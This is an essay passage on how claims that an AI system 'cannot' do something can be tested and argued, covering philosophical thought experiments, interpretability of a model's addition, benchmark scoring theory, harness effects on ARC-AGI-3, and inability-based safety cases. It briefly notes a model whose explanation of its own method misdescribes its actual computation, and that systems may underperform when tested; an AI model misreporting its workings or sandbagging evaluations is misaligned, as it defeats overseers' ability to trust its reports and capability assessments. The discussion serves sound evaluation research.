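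A model could pass this test and still misuse its own symbols, because sorting proofs isn't the same as writing them. Machine-written proofs from 2026 can test that part of the claim directly if they have been verified by a *proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. A long proof that passes must use its symbols consistently, and a model that reliably produced such proofs would refute "cannot". A published selection of successes wouldn't show how often the model's other attempts went wrong. Wentworth was describing the models of 2025, and his complaint shouldn't be applied to later models without a new test.

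Another commenter proposed keeping a running record of what each symbol means and having the model check its proof against the record. If that solved the problem, the deficit would be limited to writing proofs without such a record.

Wentworth says that even if all his explanations were wrong, he would still feel that something was missing. This is fair enough as a report of an impression. But if he dismissed every test a system passed as irrelevant to what was missing, he would be choosing tests by their results.

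### What the speaker denies

One difficulty is that people who say a system does not understand something may mean different things. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measurements and scores 83% on a test. EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, ignoring air resistance, and scores 76%. Two scientists could agree on all of this and still disagree about which system understands falling objects better.

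Chen and colleagues distinguish two main accounts of understanding, one based on abilities and the other on internal models, and two further requirements that can be added to either.

| Account or requirement | What "it does not understand falling objects" denies | Could its answers settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Success on some range of questions | Yes, if the range is stated |
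| Internal model | A suitable inner structure, such as one that links distance to time | Only indirectly |
| Suitable history | The right causal connection with falling objects | No |
| Experience | The relevant conscious experience | No |

"It does not understand" is a claim about behaviour only when it denies an ability. If LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds, it has no answer for 1.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION gives about 11 metres. EQUATION does worse where air resistance matters. A tester can report both deficits without ranking the systems, but has to decide how much each range of questions matters before saying which system understands more.

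Even people who think of understanding as an ability usually mean more by it than a test score. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers treat benchmark performance as evidence of a more general ability, which is why they test systems on new cases. Chen and colleagues also ask speakers to say whether they mean a whole class of models, one trained model, a model with tools, or a model and a person working together. This matters for the reversal curse because the original result holds for particular models with particular training, but not for all language models.

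Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, also treats understanding as an ability, but doubts that it is the same ability everywhere. We apply different criteria when we say that a schoolchild, an engineer or a mathematics professor understands calculus, just as someone can be tall for a twelve-year-old and short for a basketball player. "It does not understand calculus" is therefore incomplete until the speaker supplies a comparison class, which helps to fix the questions, the standard for right answers and the share of right answers that counts as reliable. Once the speaker has specified all three, a list of what the system would get wrong can replace "does not understand" in that context, though the same list may not work in another.

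On Stokhof's view, tests that ask people for verbal answers work because what people say is tied to other things they can do. If someone says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but can't find either on a map, we wouldn't say that she knows where Amsterdam is. This view is close to the idea of a keystone, and it explains why a correct definition from a chatbot may be poor evidence that the chatbot can do anything else.

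Stokhof concludes that chatbots without bodies can't be said to understand language as humans do, and that anyone who still calls what they do "understanding" is "forking the concept". He leaves open whether systems that also act in the world would undo the fork. People could agree on what a chatbot would say in every situation and still disagree about whether to call that "understanding". Stokhof thinks that facts about nature limit our choice of concepts without determining it, so more testing might not end that disagreement.

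## Deficits that would not show in behaviour

Some philosophers think a machine could respond correctly to everything anyone said to it and still lack understanding or intelligence. Similarly, a string quartet that replaced its missing violist with a recording of the viola part would play every note but still be one player short. If these philosophers are right, no list of wrong answers would express the machine's deficit.

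But if the other three play more slowly than usual, the recording will get ahead of them, and the player's absence will make a difference that it didn't make at the usual tempo. For each example of a hidden deficit, then, we need to ask whether it would stay hidden under all conditions or only under those in the story.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was responding to researchers who said that a program from Yale literally understood the stories it answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people readily answer that he didn't, and the program could answer such questions too.

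Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when he receives others, and they identify the symbols only by shape. The people outside call what they hand in "stories" and "questions", and what he hands back "answers". His answers become as good as a native speaker's. The argument runs as follows:

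1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program by following rules about shapes.
3. He would still not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* traces the argument to the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax (rules about symbols) isn't enough for semantics (what the symbols mean).

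According to the "systems reply", the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone insists that part of him now does, he replies that his English-speaking part knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. He accuses his opponents of assuming that right answers are enough for understanding. But his description of the Chinese part assumes that they aren't, so the exchange does little to settle whether they are.

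Part of what the man lacks is a capability. Someone who reads both languages can say in English what a Chinese story is about, and the man can't. If a note in Chinese told him that the building was on fire, he would write a suitable reply and stay at his desk. We can state both deficits without mental words. We could also remove them by adding rules for translation and for leaving burning buildings, but that wouldn't satisfy Searle, who holds that a person could follow any purely formal rules without understanding anything. He thinks the man would still lack *intentionality* (the property of being about something), which he says the causal powers of the brain produce, but this remaining deficit is not one of capability.

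### Doing and feeling

If something can be missing whatever the system does, the real subject may be consciousness. In *Doing and Feeling*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad distinguishes what a system does from whether it feels anything, and defines a conscious state as one that it feels like something to be in. Burglar alarms and language models can both detect and report their own internal states, and he finds the models remarkably articulate about theirs. But if nobody feels these states, he regards the reporting as just another physical process. He also rejects Block's division of consciousness into two kinds, because he thinks feeling is the only kind.

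On this view, a model that adds correctly but feels nothing lacks something, but not a capability, and the same goes for Block's billion people with radios. The view implies that a full account of what a system does leaves open whether it feels anything. Feeling may still affect what people do, since pain plainly seems to make them pull their hands away from hot stoves. People who have feeling in mind when they say that a model does not understand contracts should say so, because their listeners will otherwise expect it to make mistakes about contracts.

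### The lookup machine

Block's example doesn't rely on consciousness or on claims about programs in general. It was his reason for denying that the capacity to converse sensibly is sufficient for intelligence. Block argues in these steps:

1. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. A large, patient team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible.
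3. A machine could store the list. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. It deals with the judge's later sentences in the same way.
4. The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed during the hour.
5. It would nevertheless have "the intelligence of a toaster", since every clever reply came from the programmers.
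6. So the capacity to respond sensibly isn't sufficient for intelligence.

Most of the disagreement is about step 5. Block supports it with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, his good moves are no evidence that he is intelligent. The comparison is imperfect, because Jones could not keep playing well if one grandmaster left, whereas nothing would expose the machine within the hour.

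Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its information processing lacks sufficient "richness", which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He admits he can't say much more. He doesn't think the machine's history is the reason, since it would be no more intelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

The missing item is therefore a kind of processing, which we can report without mental words. Neither "it finds its replies by searching a list" nor "its answers are ten too low" uses any. But the first statement describes how the machine works, and we need a further argument to show that working this way is a defect. The complaint that language models merely predict the next word needs such an argument too. Rapaport (2025) points out in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* that human brains ultimately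 just fire neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that this somehow yields meaning.

The lookup machine's one visible deficit is that it has nothing to say after an hour. Block replies that people have limits too, since none could keep talking for five hundred years. One could object that people could go on if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. Block answers that nobody can state this condition without separating memory, motives and language processing, which he thinks requires mental notions.

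This answer is less convincing for artefacts. An engineer can ask, without using any mental words, what a machine would do with twice as much blank storage. Blank storage wouldn't help the lookup machine, which has no new replies to put there. But it could let a machine that adds column by column handle longer numbers.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares two claims about faking. "Peter isn't really sick, he's just faking it" makes sense because an illness has a hidden cause, such as a germ. "Pietro isn't really fluent in Italian, he's just faking it" is silly if you have just spent an hour talking to him in perfect Italian. Searle and Block treat intelligence like an illness, with intentionality or rich processing as the hidden cause. Shieber notes Daniel Dennett's objection that Searle's hidden cause is really consciousness. Whatever the right view of intelligence,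 "cannot add" and "cannot translate" are usually claims like the one about Pietro's Italian.

### How big the table would have to be

Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, replaces Chinese conversation with sums. In his Summation Room, someone who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has a book for looking up the totals. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty. The person follows the numbers to the right entry and copies out the total. Levesque agrees that this person isn't adding.

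But Book A can't exist, because it would need

$$(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$$

entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$, which is higher than the usual estimates, and even then every atom would have to store $10^{100}$ entries. A partial table is no help. He takes $10^{20}$ entries to be about the most anyone could build, and the chance of finding a random list among them would be 1 in $10^{180}$.

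Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a table of single-digit sums and four short procedures. To add 7 to 158, for example, the person looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, keeps the 5 as the last digit and carries the 1. Looking up the carried 1 with the tens digit, 5, gives 06, and looking up the carried 0 with the hundreds digit, 1, gives 01, so the answer is 165. The other procedures repeat this down each column and then move one column to the left. Levesque claims that anyone who learns Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

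He doesn't object to all use of tables. He thinks a person who added the list of twenty numbers with a device that looks up the sum of any two ten-digit numbers would still be adding, but with unusually large "digits". He concludes that a physical system can get all the sums right only by taking the numbers apart, finding simpler sums and combining the results. He thinks Chinese conversation is much harder to fake than addition, and infers that anyone who memorised a working rule book for Chinese would know Chinese.

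The argument against a pure table is convincing, and a few correct answers to random lists are enough to rule one out. But a tester can never observe that a system gets *all* the sums right. Suppose a system follows Book B but makes a mistake whenever a column consists of twenty nines. About one random list in $10^{19}$ has such a column, so even a billion correct answers to random lists wouldn't rule out this deficit.

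The extension to Chinese has a different weakness. Levesque accepts that someone who has learned Book B may not realise that he is dealing with numbers. If we showed this person three apples in one bowl and four in another, Book B has no instruction that would lead him to write down 3 and 4. Searle could say that the man in his room is in the same position, since he produces the right symbols without knowing what they are about. The size of the table shows that Levesque's pupil has a capability, but Searle was asking whether the man understands the symbols.

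Shieber makes a related argument about the Turing test, in two steps. The first concerns sampling. Suppose a machine would respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. If a judge picks $k$ of these at random, the probability that the machine does well in more than three quarters of them is less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

This probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. A machine that passes many such tests therefore almost certainly has a general capacity. The exact figures are idealised, because real judges don't pick conversations at random from all the possible ones.

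The second step concerns storage. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so a table that covered even half of them would have to grow at the same rate. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, starts from an estimate that the universe can hold $10^{120}$ bits and rounds it up to $10^{200}$ to be safe. A table of that size could cover conversations with about $\log_2 10^{200}$, or roughly 670, bits of information. English carries about one bit per letter, so the table would fail after some 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk.

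Block had anticipated this objection. He estimated that an hour's conversation would require $10^{1500}$ strings of sentences, but replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. If "intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly" is a claim about the concept of intelligence, one possible counterexample refutes it, as Shieber accepts.

The two sides are answering different questions. Block is right that the concept of intelligence involves more than the capacity to respond sensibly. But a deficit report describes a particular physical system, and a physical system that can keep up any long conversation can't be an exhaustive lookup table.

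As Block suggests, a real system could still be a smaller lookup table than the one in the thought experiment, with some tricks added. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the machine in the thought experiment must be exhaustive and mustn't rely on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That seems a fair rule there, but the tricks matter more when testing a real system, because they are easy to build and fail on questions that a tester can look for.

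### Looking inside an adding model

A memorised table and a general method can give the same answer to every tested sum and different answers to longer ones. Levesque observes that Book B, which contains the method, would need perhaps one more page to handle lists of any length, but Book A, which contains the table, couldn't be adapted. Someone who could see which of the two a system used could predict this difference without testing it.

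In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to find out which method Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to answer 36 + 59. They built an approximation of the model that is easier to interpret, using components that respond to recognisable features of a text, and mapped how these components influence one another. They then altered the corresponding activity in the original model to check parts of the map.

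The model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the total at about 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a stored association between numbers ending in 6 and 9 and a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. The last-digit path was also active in texts that didn't ask for a sum, such as a list of references in which the year of publication depended on the journal's volume number, so the model hadn't just memorised "36 + 59 = 95".

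When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The tracing showed no sign of this method. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had developed a different method for doing them.

On a simple reading of the mechanism, the model picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, but 89 would lead to 85. A fault in the estimating path would therefore make answers wrong by exactly ten, in either direction. A fault in the last-digit path would make the last digit wrong. A model that drops the carry also answers 85 to 36 + 59, but its answers are never ten too high. Someone who knows the mechanism can therefore predict which other sums would distinguish a dropped carry from a faulty estimate.

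A model's incorrect explanation of how it computed a sum is a different sort of deficit. Both the sum and the explanation look right to anyone who can't see inside the model. We can describe the deficit without mental words by saying that the model's account of its method would stay the same if engineers changed the method. This description is still about what the model would do, but whether the account is correct depends on the method the model uses internally. The internal evidence therefore helps us predict the output and is also part of what makes it an error.

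### Indicators of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings of this type can be evidence of understanding, which they take to consist in seeing connections. They distinguish three levels by internal structure. A model has *conceptual* understanding when an internal feature connects the different ways one thing can appear. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it links such features to represent facts and tracks changes in them. It has *principled* understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and uses a compact mechanism that connects them.

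They also stress that models often run several mechanisms for the same task at once, as Claude did with its two paths, and they think this makes a model's understanding very different from ours.

Each level suggests a test that can be described without mentalistic vocabulary. A model with a single feature for a number should do as well with "thirty-six" as with "36". A model that keeps track of facts should change its answer about where a key is after reading that someone moved it from a drawer to a coat pocket. A model with a general mechanism for sums should solve sums it has never seen. If a model has the structure but fails the test, another mechanism may be interfering, or the researchers may have misread the structure.

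In these cases, the inner evidence gives us better grounds for believing a dispositional specification without changing its content. Book B is the extreme case, because a mathematician can read it and prove that it gives the right total for all $10^{200}$ lists, which no amount of testing could establish. Claude's workings are much harder to read. The Anthropic researchers report that their tracing gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

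It is harder to say whether knowing a system's inner structure would add anything if we already knew every answer it would ever give. Suppose one machine looks up two-digit sums in a complete table of all 8,100, and another adds the units, the tens and then the carry, using Levesque's table of single-digit sums. They give the same answers. If an engineer corrupts one entry in each table, the first machine gets one sum wrong. The second gets 180 wrong if the damaged entry is the one for 7 and 8, in that order, because it uses that entry in both columns.

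The statement "if someone corrupted this entry, 180 sums would come out wrong" is a conditional, just like "if someone struck this glass, it would break". If a specification may include conditionals about changes inside the system, it can cover much of what Block means by the character of a machine's processing. If it may mention only questions and answers, both machines satisfy the same specification, which leaves out the difference between them. An engineer needs to know that difference to maintain the machines, even though it doesn't affect the totals they give.

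## How evaluations support the claim that a system cannot do something

Most testers can't trace a system's inner workings, so they have to base their claims on its answers. Suppose a tester gives 60 sums to M, the model that ignores all but the last four digits of each number. The numbers are picked at random from 0 to 99,999. M gets only 1% of such sums right, so it has a 55% chance of getting all 60 wrong. If it does, the tester might report that M cannot add, although M gets every sum of four-digit numbers right.

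### From a score to a claim

A score supports a claim only about some *construct*, the property the tester wants to measure. A score of 0 out of 60 on these questions is good evidence that M doesn't reliably add five-digit numbers, but almost no evidence about whether it can add shorter numbers.

Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) often have the same problem. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated the questions in 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand. Many benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the demand they were designed to test, or also made heavy demands of other kinds. If a chemistry question also requires difficult arithmetic, a system may get it wrong because of the arithmetic alone.

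High scores can mislead too. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, up from a previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, credited stronger logical reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. If he is right, "reasoning" is too broad a term for what improved.

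The success condition also affects what a failure means. A tester might put ten simple additions in one exercise and count it as a success only when all ten answers are right. Zhou and colleagues call this *amalgamation*. As with the long lists of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a low score may then reflect occasional slips rather than an inability to add.

The wording of a question is one of the background conditions, and benchmarks usually word each question only one way. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that the same people or procedure usually produce all the wordings. If a model does badly with that style of question, adding more questions in the same style won't average out the effect. Testers can reword each question several times, but they still have to assume that their rewordings resemble what users would type.

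The last step is to combine the results. Zhou and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, which averaged 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. We can't tell from that average how the model's chances differ between easy and hard problems. For M, two figures would be far more useful than an average: 100% when both numbers are below 10,000, and 0% otherwise.

### What the score is supposed to measure

Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability is already assuming a theory of what a capability is. Most benchmarks implicitly use *classical test theory*, in which a score is a true score plus random error:

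$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon$$

The measurement error averages zero and doesn't depend on the true score. In practice, testers report the share of right answers, counting every question equally. "Cannot" then means that this share is too low on this set of questions.

*Item response theory*, which underlies many adaptive school tests, treats ability as a hidden quantity that makes right answers more or less likely. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues took their starting formula for capability from it: $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is a question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, a system's chance of answering correctly is 12% if its ability is 0, 50% if it is 2, and 88% if it is 4. Two systems that get the same number of questions right can have different abilities, because mistakes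 on questions with a high $a$ count for more.

A single ability value poorly describes the model that drops the carry. It gets 41,203 + 12,314 right, because no column adds up to ten or more, but it gets 47 + 38 wrong, which most people would find easier. The formula would give this model a middling ability, which would hide the fact that its mistakes depend on whether a sum requires carrying.

*Cognitive diagnostic models* handle this case better. The tester lists some skills and states which ones each question requires. If a question requires all of its listed skills, then

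$$P(\text{right answer}) = \begin{cases} 1-s_i & \text{if the system has every required skill} \\ g_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is the probability of a slip and $g_i$ is the probability of being right anyway. For the model that drops the carry, the two skills could be adding a column and carrying. With no slips and no lucky answers, a system with only the first skill gets 41 + 38 right every time and 47 + 38 wrong every time. "Skill" and "guess" sound mental, but in the formula they are a zero or a one and a rate.

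The weakness of this approach is that its results depend on which skills the tester lists. Jo and Wilson tested seven openly available language models on eight tasks, including recommending films and detecting sarcasm. One analysis could account for poor film recommendations only by lowering the estimate of a model's social reasoning. A second analysis added "world knowledge" as a skill that could affect the others, and the estimates for social reasoning rose markedly, even though the models' answers hadn't changed. Anyone who had reported a deficit in social reasoning from the first analysis would have had to withdraw or qualify that claim after the second.

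Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but they could disagree about how well one model did on different tasks. A Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because that task's questions were easier. Jo and Wilson don't claim any theory is best. They ask evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" that states what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which conditions varied, and whether the conclusion holds under another theory. I think the last item matters most for a deficit report.

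### Scales of demand

Item response theory usually estimates a question's difficulty from how a population of test-takers performed. When new models join the population, the estimates can change even for an unaltered model. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by rating the questions directly. They wrote 18 rubrics with levels from 0 to 5 or more, and had GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 questions. Its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people. The *ADELE technical blog* describes this as defining capabilities in advance instead of discovering them in the data.

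To measure one ability, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level, plot the success rate at each level, and fit a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B's ability for knowledge of natural science was 4.3, and the model got 62% of the roughly 3,800 selected questions right. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5 would lower the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level wouldn't change.

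These scales can also show where a system falls short. Suppose its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the system to fail because of the second requirement, and we can check this with a similar question that requires less of the second ability. The researchers also trained simple programs to predict a model's successes from the ratings. On unfamiliar benchmarks, these programs predicted more accurately than ones that used the text of the questions. A label such as "logical reasoning" is more credible if it helps to predict new failures.

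Whether the rubrics use mental words depends on the scale:

| Scale | How the rubric sets the level | Mental words |
|---|---|---|
| Unguessability | By the number of answer options | Almost none |
| Volume | By the time a "fully competent, experienced and motivated" person needs | "Motivated", applied to a person |
| Knowledge of formal science | By stage of education, from elementary to graduate school | "Knowledge" and "understanding" |
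| Critical thinking | By how much someone must monitor their own thinking | Throughout |
| Mind modelling | By how much someone must reason about beliefs, desires and emotions | Throughout |

Most of these words describe what a question requires of whoever answers it. "The model gets fewer than half of the level-5 questions right" ascribes no state of mind to the model, so it meets the weak demand. It fails the middle demand because the rubrics that use these words are part of the test. A tester can remove the words by publishing the questions with their ratings, so that anyone can check the model's answers without reading a rubric. Rating a new question would still require the rubric.

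A scale with a mental-sounding name can also have a mechanical success condition. One example from the rubric for "knowns and unknowns" is to add 164,942 and 26,250,737 and report whether the answer is right. A response succeeds if it labels a correct sum as right or an incorrect sum as wrong. This condition contains no mental words, but a program that always answered "0, which is wrong" would get full marks. To exclude such a program, the tester would need to score the sums separately.

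### Human time as a scale

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a scale with hardly any mental words: how long a task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people on tasks drawn mostly from software and research, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and fitted the curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

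where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the system's *50% time horizon*, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the system succeeds half the time. The horizon isn't how long the system itself works, which may be much less.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. These figures imply that $\beta$ is about 0.7. If the curve held that far, the 99% horizon would be under 40 seconds. So the claim that this model couldn't do half-hour tasks is false if the required success rate is 50% and true if it is 80%.

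A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour might always succeed on half of the hour-long tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might have an even chance on each task. Retrying helps only in the second case. Reporting results task by task would distinguish the two.

The time a task takes a person also combines length with difficulty. Someone might spend an hour on one hard proof or on several hundred easy sums. Zhou and colleagues use almost the same quantity in their Volume scale, but they treat it as making a question harder without requiring more of any particular ability. METR's scale is therefore good for predicting whether a system will finish a job, but it is a poor way to identify which abilities the system lacks.

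The method also needs tasks that the best systems often fail. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A lower bound like this can't support the claim that the model fails on longer tasks. Modelling choices also affect the estimates, and a correction in March 2026 lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%.

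### One model, two harnesses

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the harness. Its games come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and goal by acting. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of scores for the same model on the same semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
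| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to keep earlier work available. The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% also come from different effort settings, but the two harnesses still differ by almost 36 points when both run at maximum effort. At that setting, the adapter runs also cost less, at \$17,332 against \$26,098.

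Suppose a tester counts 90% as success. "GPT-6 Astra can't do this" is true if only the Standard harness is admissible, but false if the adapter is also admissible, because the earlier definition of "can" requires only one set of conditions under which the model succeeds. The Standard scores still show a real deficit. The model does much worse when it has to rely on notes it selects, which matters to anyone who plans to use it that way.

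OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time and 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the finding. Changing one setting at a time would show how much each contributes.

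The tester still needs a rule about which harnesses to allow. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports one from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He excludes harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, and accepts general settings available to every customer. An earlier result supports this distinction. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, with a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained a strategy for the familiar game, much as a prompt can contain a table of sums.

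Comparisons between models are unreliable when the harness also changes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. ARC Prize now says its leaderboard will report results from both harnesses and label them clearly.

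### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but this doesn't mean that people score 100%. As The Decoder explained when the benchmark was launched, each level is scored by

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{actions by the human baseline}}{\text{actions by the AI system}}\right)^2\right)$$

and later levels count for more. If the baseline is 10 actions and a system needs 100, it scores 1% for a level that it completed. So Astra's 62.7% doesn't mean that it failed 37.3% of the levels.

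OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Someone who completed every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would get that score. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore scored below the average tester in both harnesses, but only 10 points below in the harness where it did better.

The score also depends on the choice of baseline. The Decoder described it at launch as the second-best of ten first-time players, whereas ARC Prize's account of Astra describes it as the median among players who completed the level, from tests with about 500 members of the public. Suppose ten people finish a level in 20, 22, 24 and so on up to 38 actions. A system that takes 25 beats the median of 29 but would score 77% against the second-best player's 22.

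Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence against the claim that Astra needs more experience than people do to learn such games. But the median leaves out people who didn't finish, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says the result doesn't establish artificial general intelligence.

### Why failures prove so little

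Suppose a tester runs a system 60 times on a dangerous task and it fails every time. If the runs are independent and the system's true success rate is $p$, the probability of this result is

$$(1-p)^{60}$$

which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 4.9%. By the usual statistical standard, then, 60 failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 1 in 20. Someone who could try 100 times at that rate would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Bringing the upper limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

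Even this assumes that the runs are independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 60 runs of that prompt amount to one trial. The limit also applies only to the conditions that the tester sampled. GPT-6 Astra fell short of 63% at all six effort settings of the Standard harness, and more runs there would not have shown what it could do with the adapter. Similarly, more runs under an output limit, or another of the obstructing factors described earlier, would not show what a system could do without it. A system may also perform worse when it is tested than it otherwise would.

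Trying many prompts creates a different risk, that of mistaking luck for success. On 20 true-or-false questions, a system that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If the tester tries 50 prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt reaches 15 is 65%. The solution is to retest the best prompt on new questions.

### Arguing that a system is safe because it can't

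Developers need such claims anyway. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable in a given setting. An *inability argument* is a safety case that rests on the claim that the system isn't capable enough to cause the harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out a template in *Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument*. For cyberattacks, it works roughly as follows:

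1. Identify the ways in which the system could cause unacceptable harm, for example by helping an unskilled attacker.
2. For each one, choose *proxy tasks*, which are safe to run and stand in for the harmful activity.
3. Specify the tools, prompts, budget and human help that the system will get.
4. Run the tests and argue from the failures back to the original risk.

The inference from step 4 to safety is sound only if success at the harmful activity would require success at the proxy. Suppose the proxy is to break into a test server without help, but a real attacker could help the system past the point where it got stuck. The system would fail the proxy and still be dangerous. If the system fails an easier proxy, the argument is stronger, but a capable system is more likely to pass, and then the argument can't be made.

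An argument can be no stronger than its weakest step, and it is often weaker. If it has five independent steps and each is 95% likely to be sound, the whole argument is only 77% likely to be. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found it hard to justify the figures, though the attempt helped to improve the argument. One reason for the difficulty is that a test score is direct evidence for only some of the steps. For example, no number of failed runs can show that the list of risks in step 1 is complete.

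An inability argument can also fail without anyone showing that the system is dangerous. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra, which it hadn't yet released, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety rules. This meant that OpenAI no longer had good enough evidence that Astra couldn't carry out critical attacks, not that Astra could. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, and on 1 September it designated Astra as its first model at the critical level. When a system hasn't been shown to be unable to do something, it can be sensible to take precautions as if it could, even though this doesn't justify describing it as able.

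### A trial with novices

Some capabilities belong to a person and a model working together, and tests of the model alone may not reveal them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Two groups attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology procedure. One group could use the internet, and the other could use both the internet and language models.

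Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core procedure, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The difference was far from statistically significant ($p = 0.759$), and a fair headline could be that the models didn't help novices finish.

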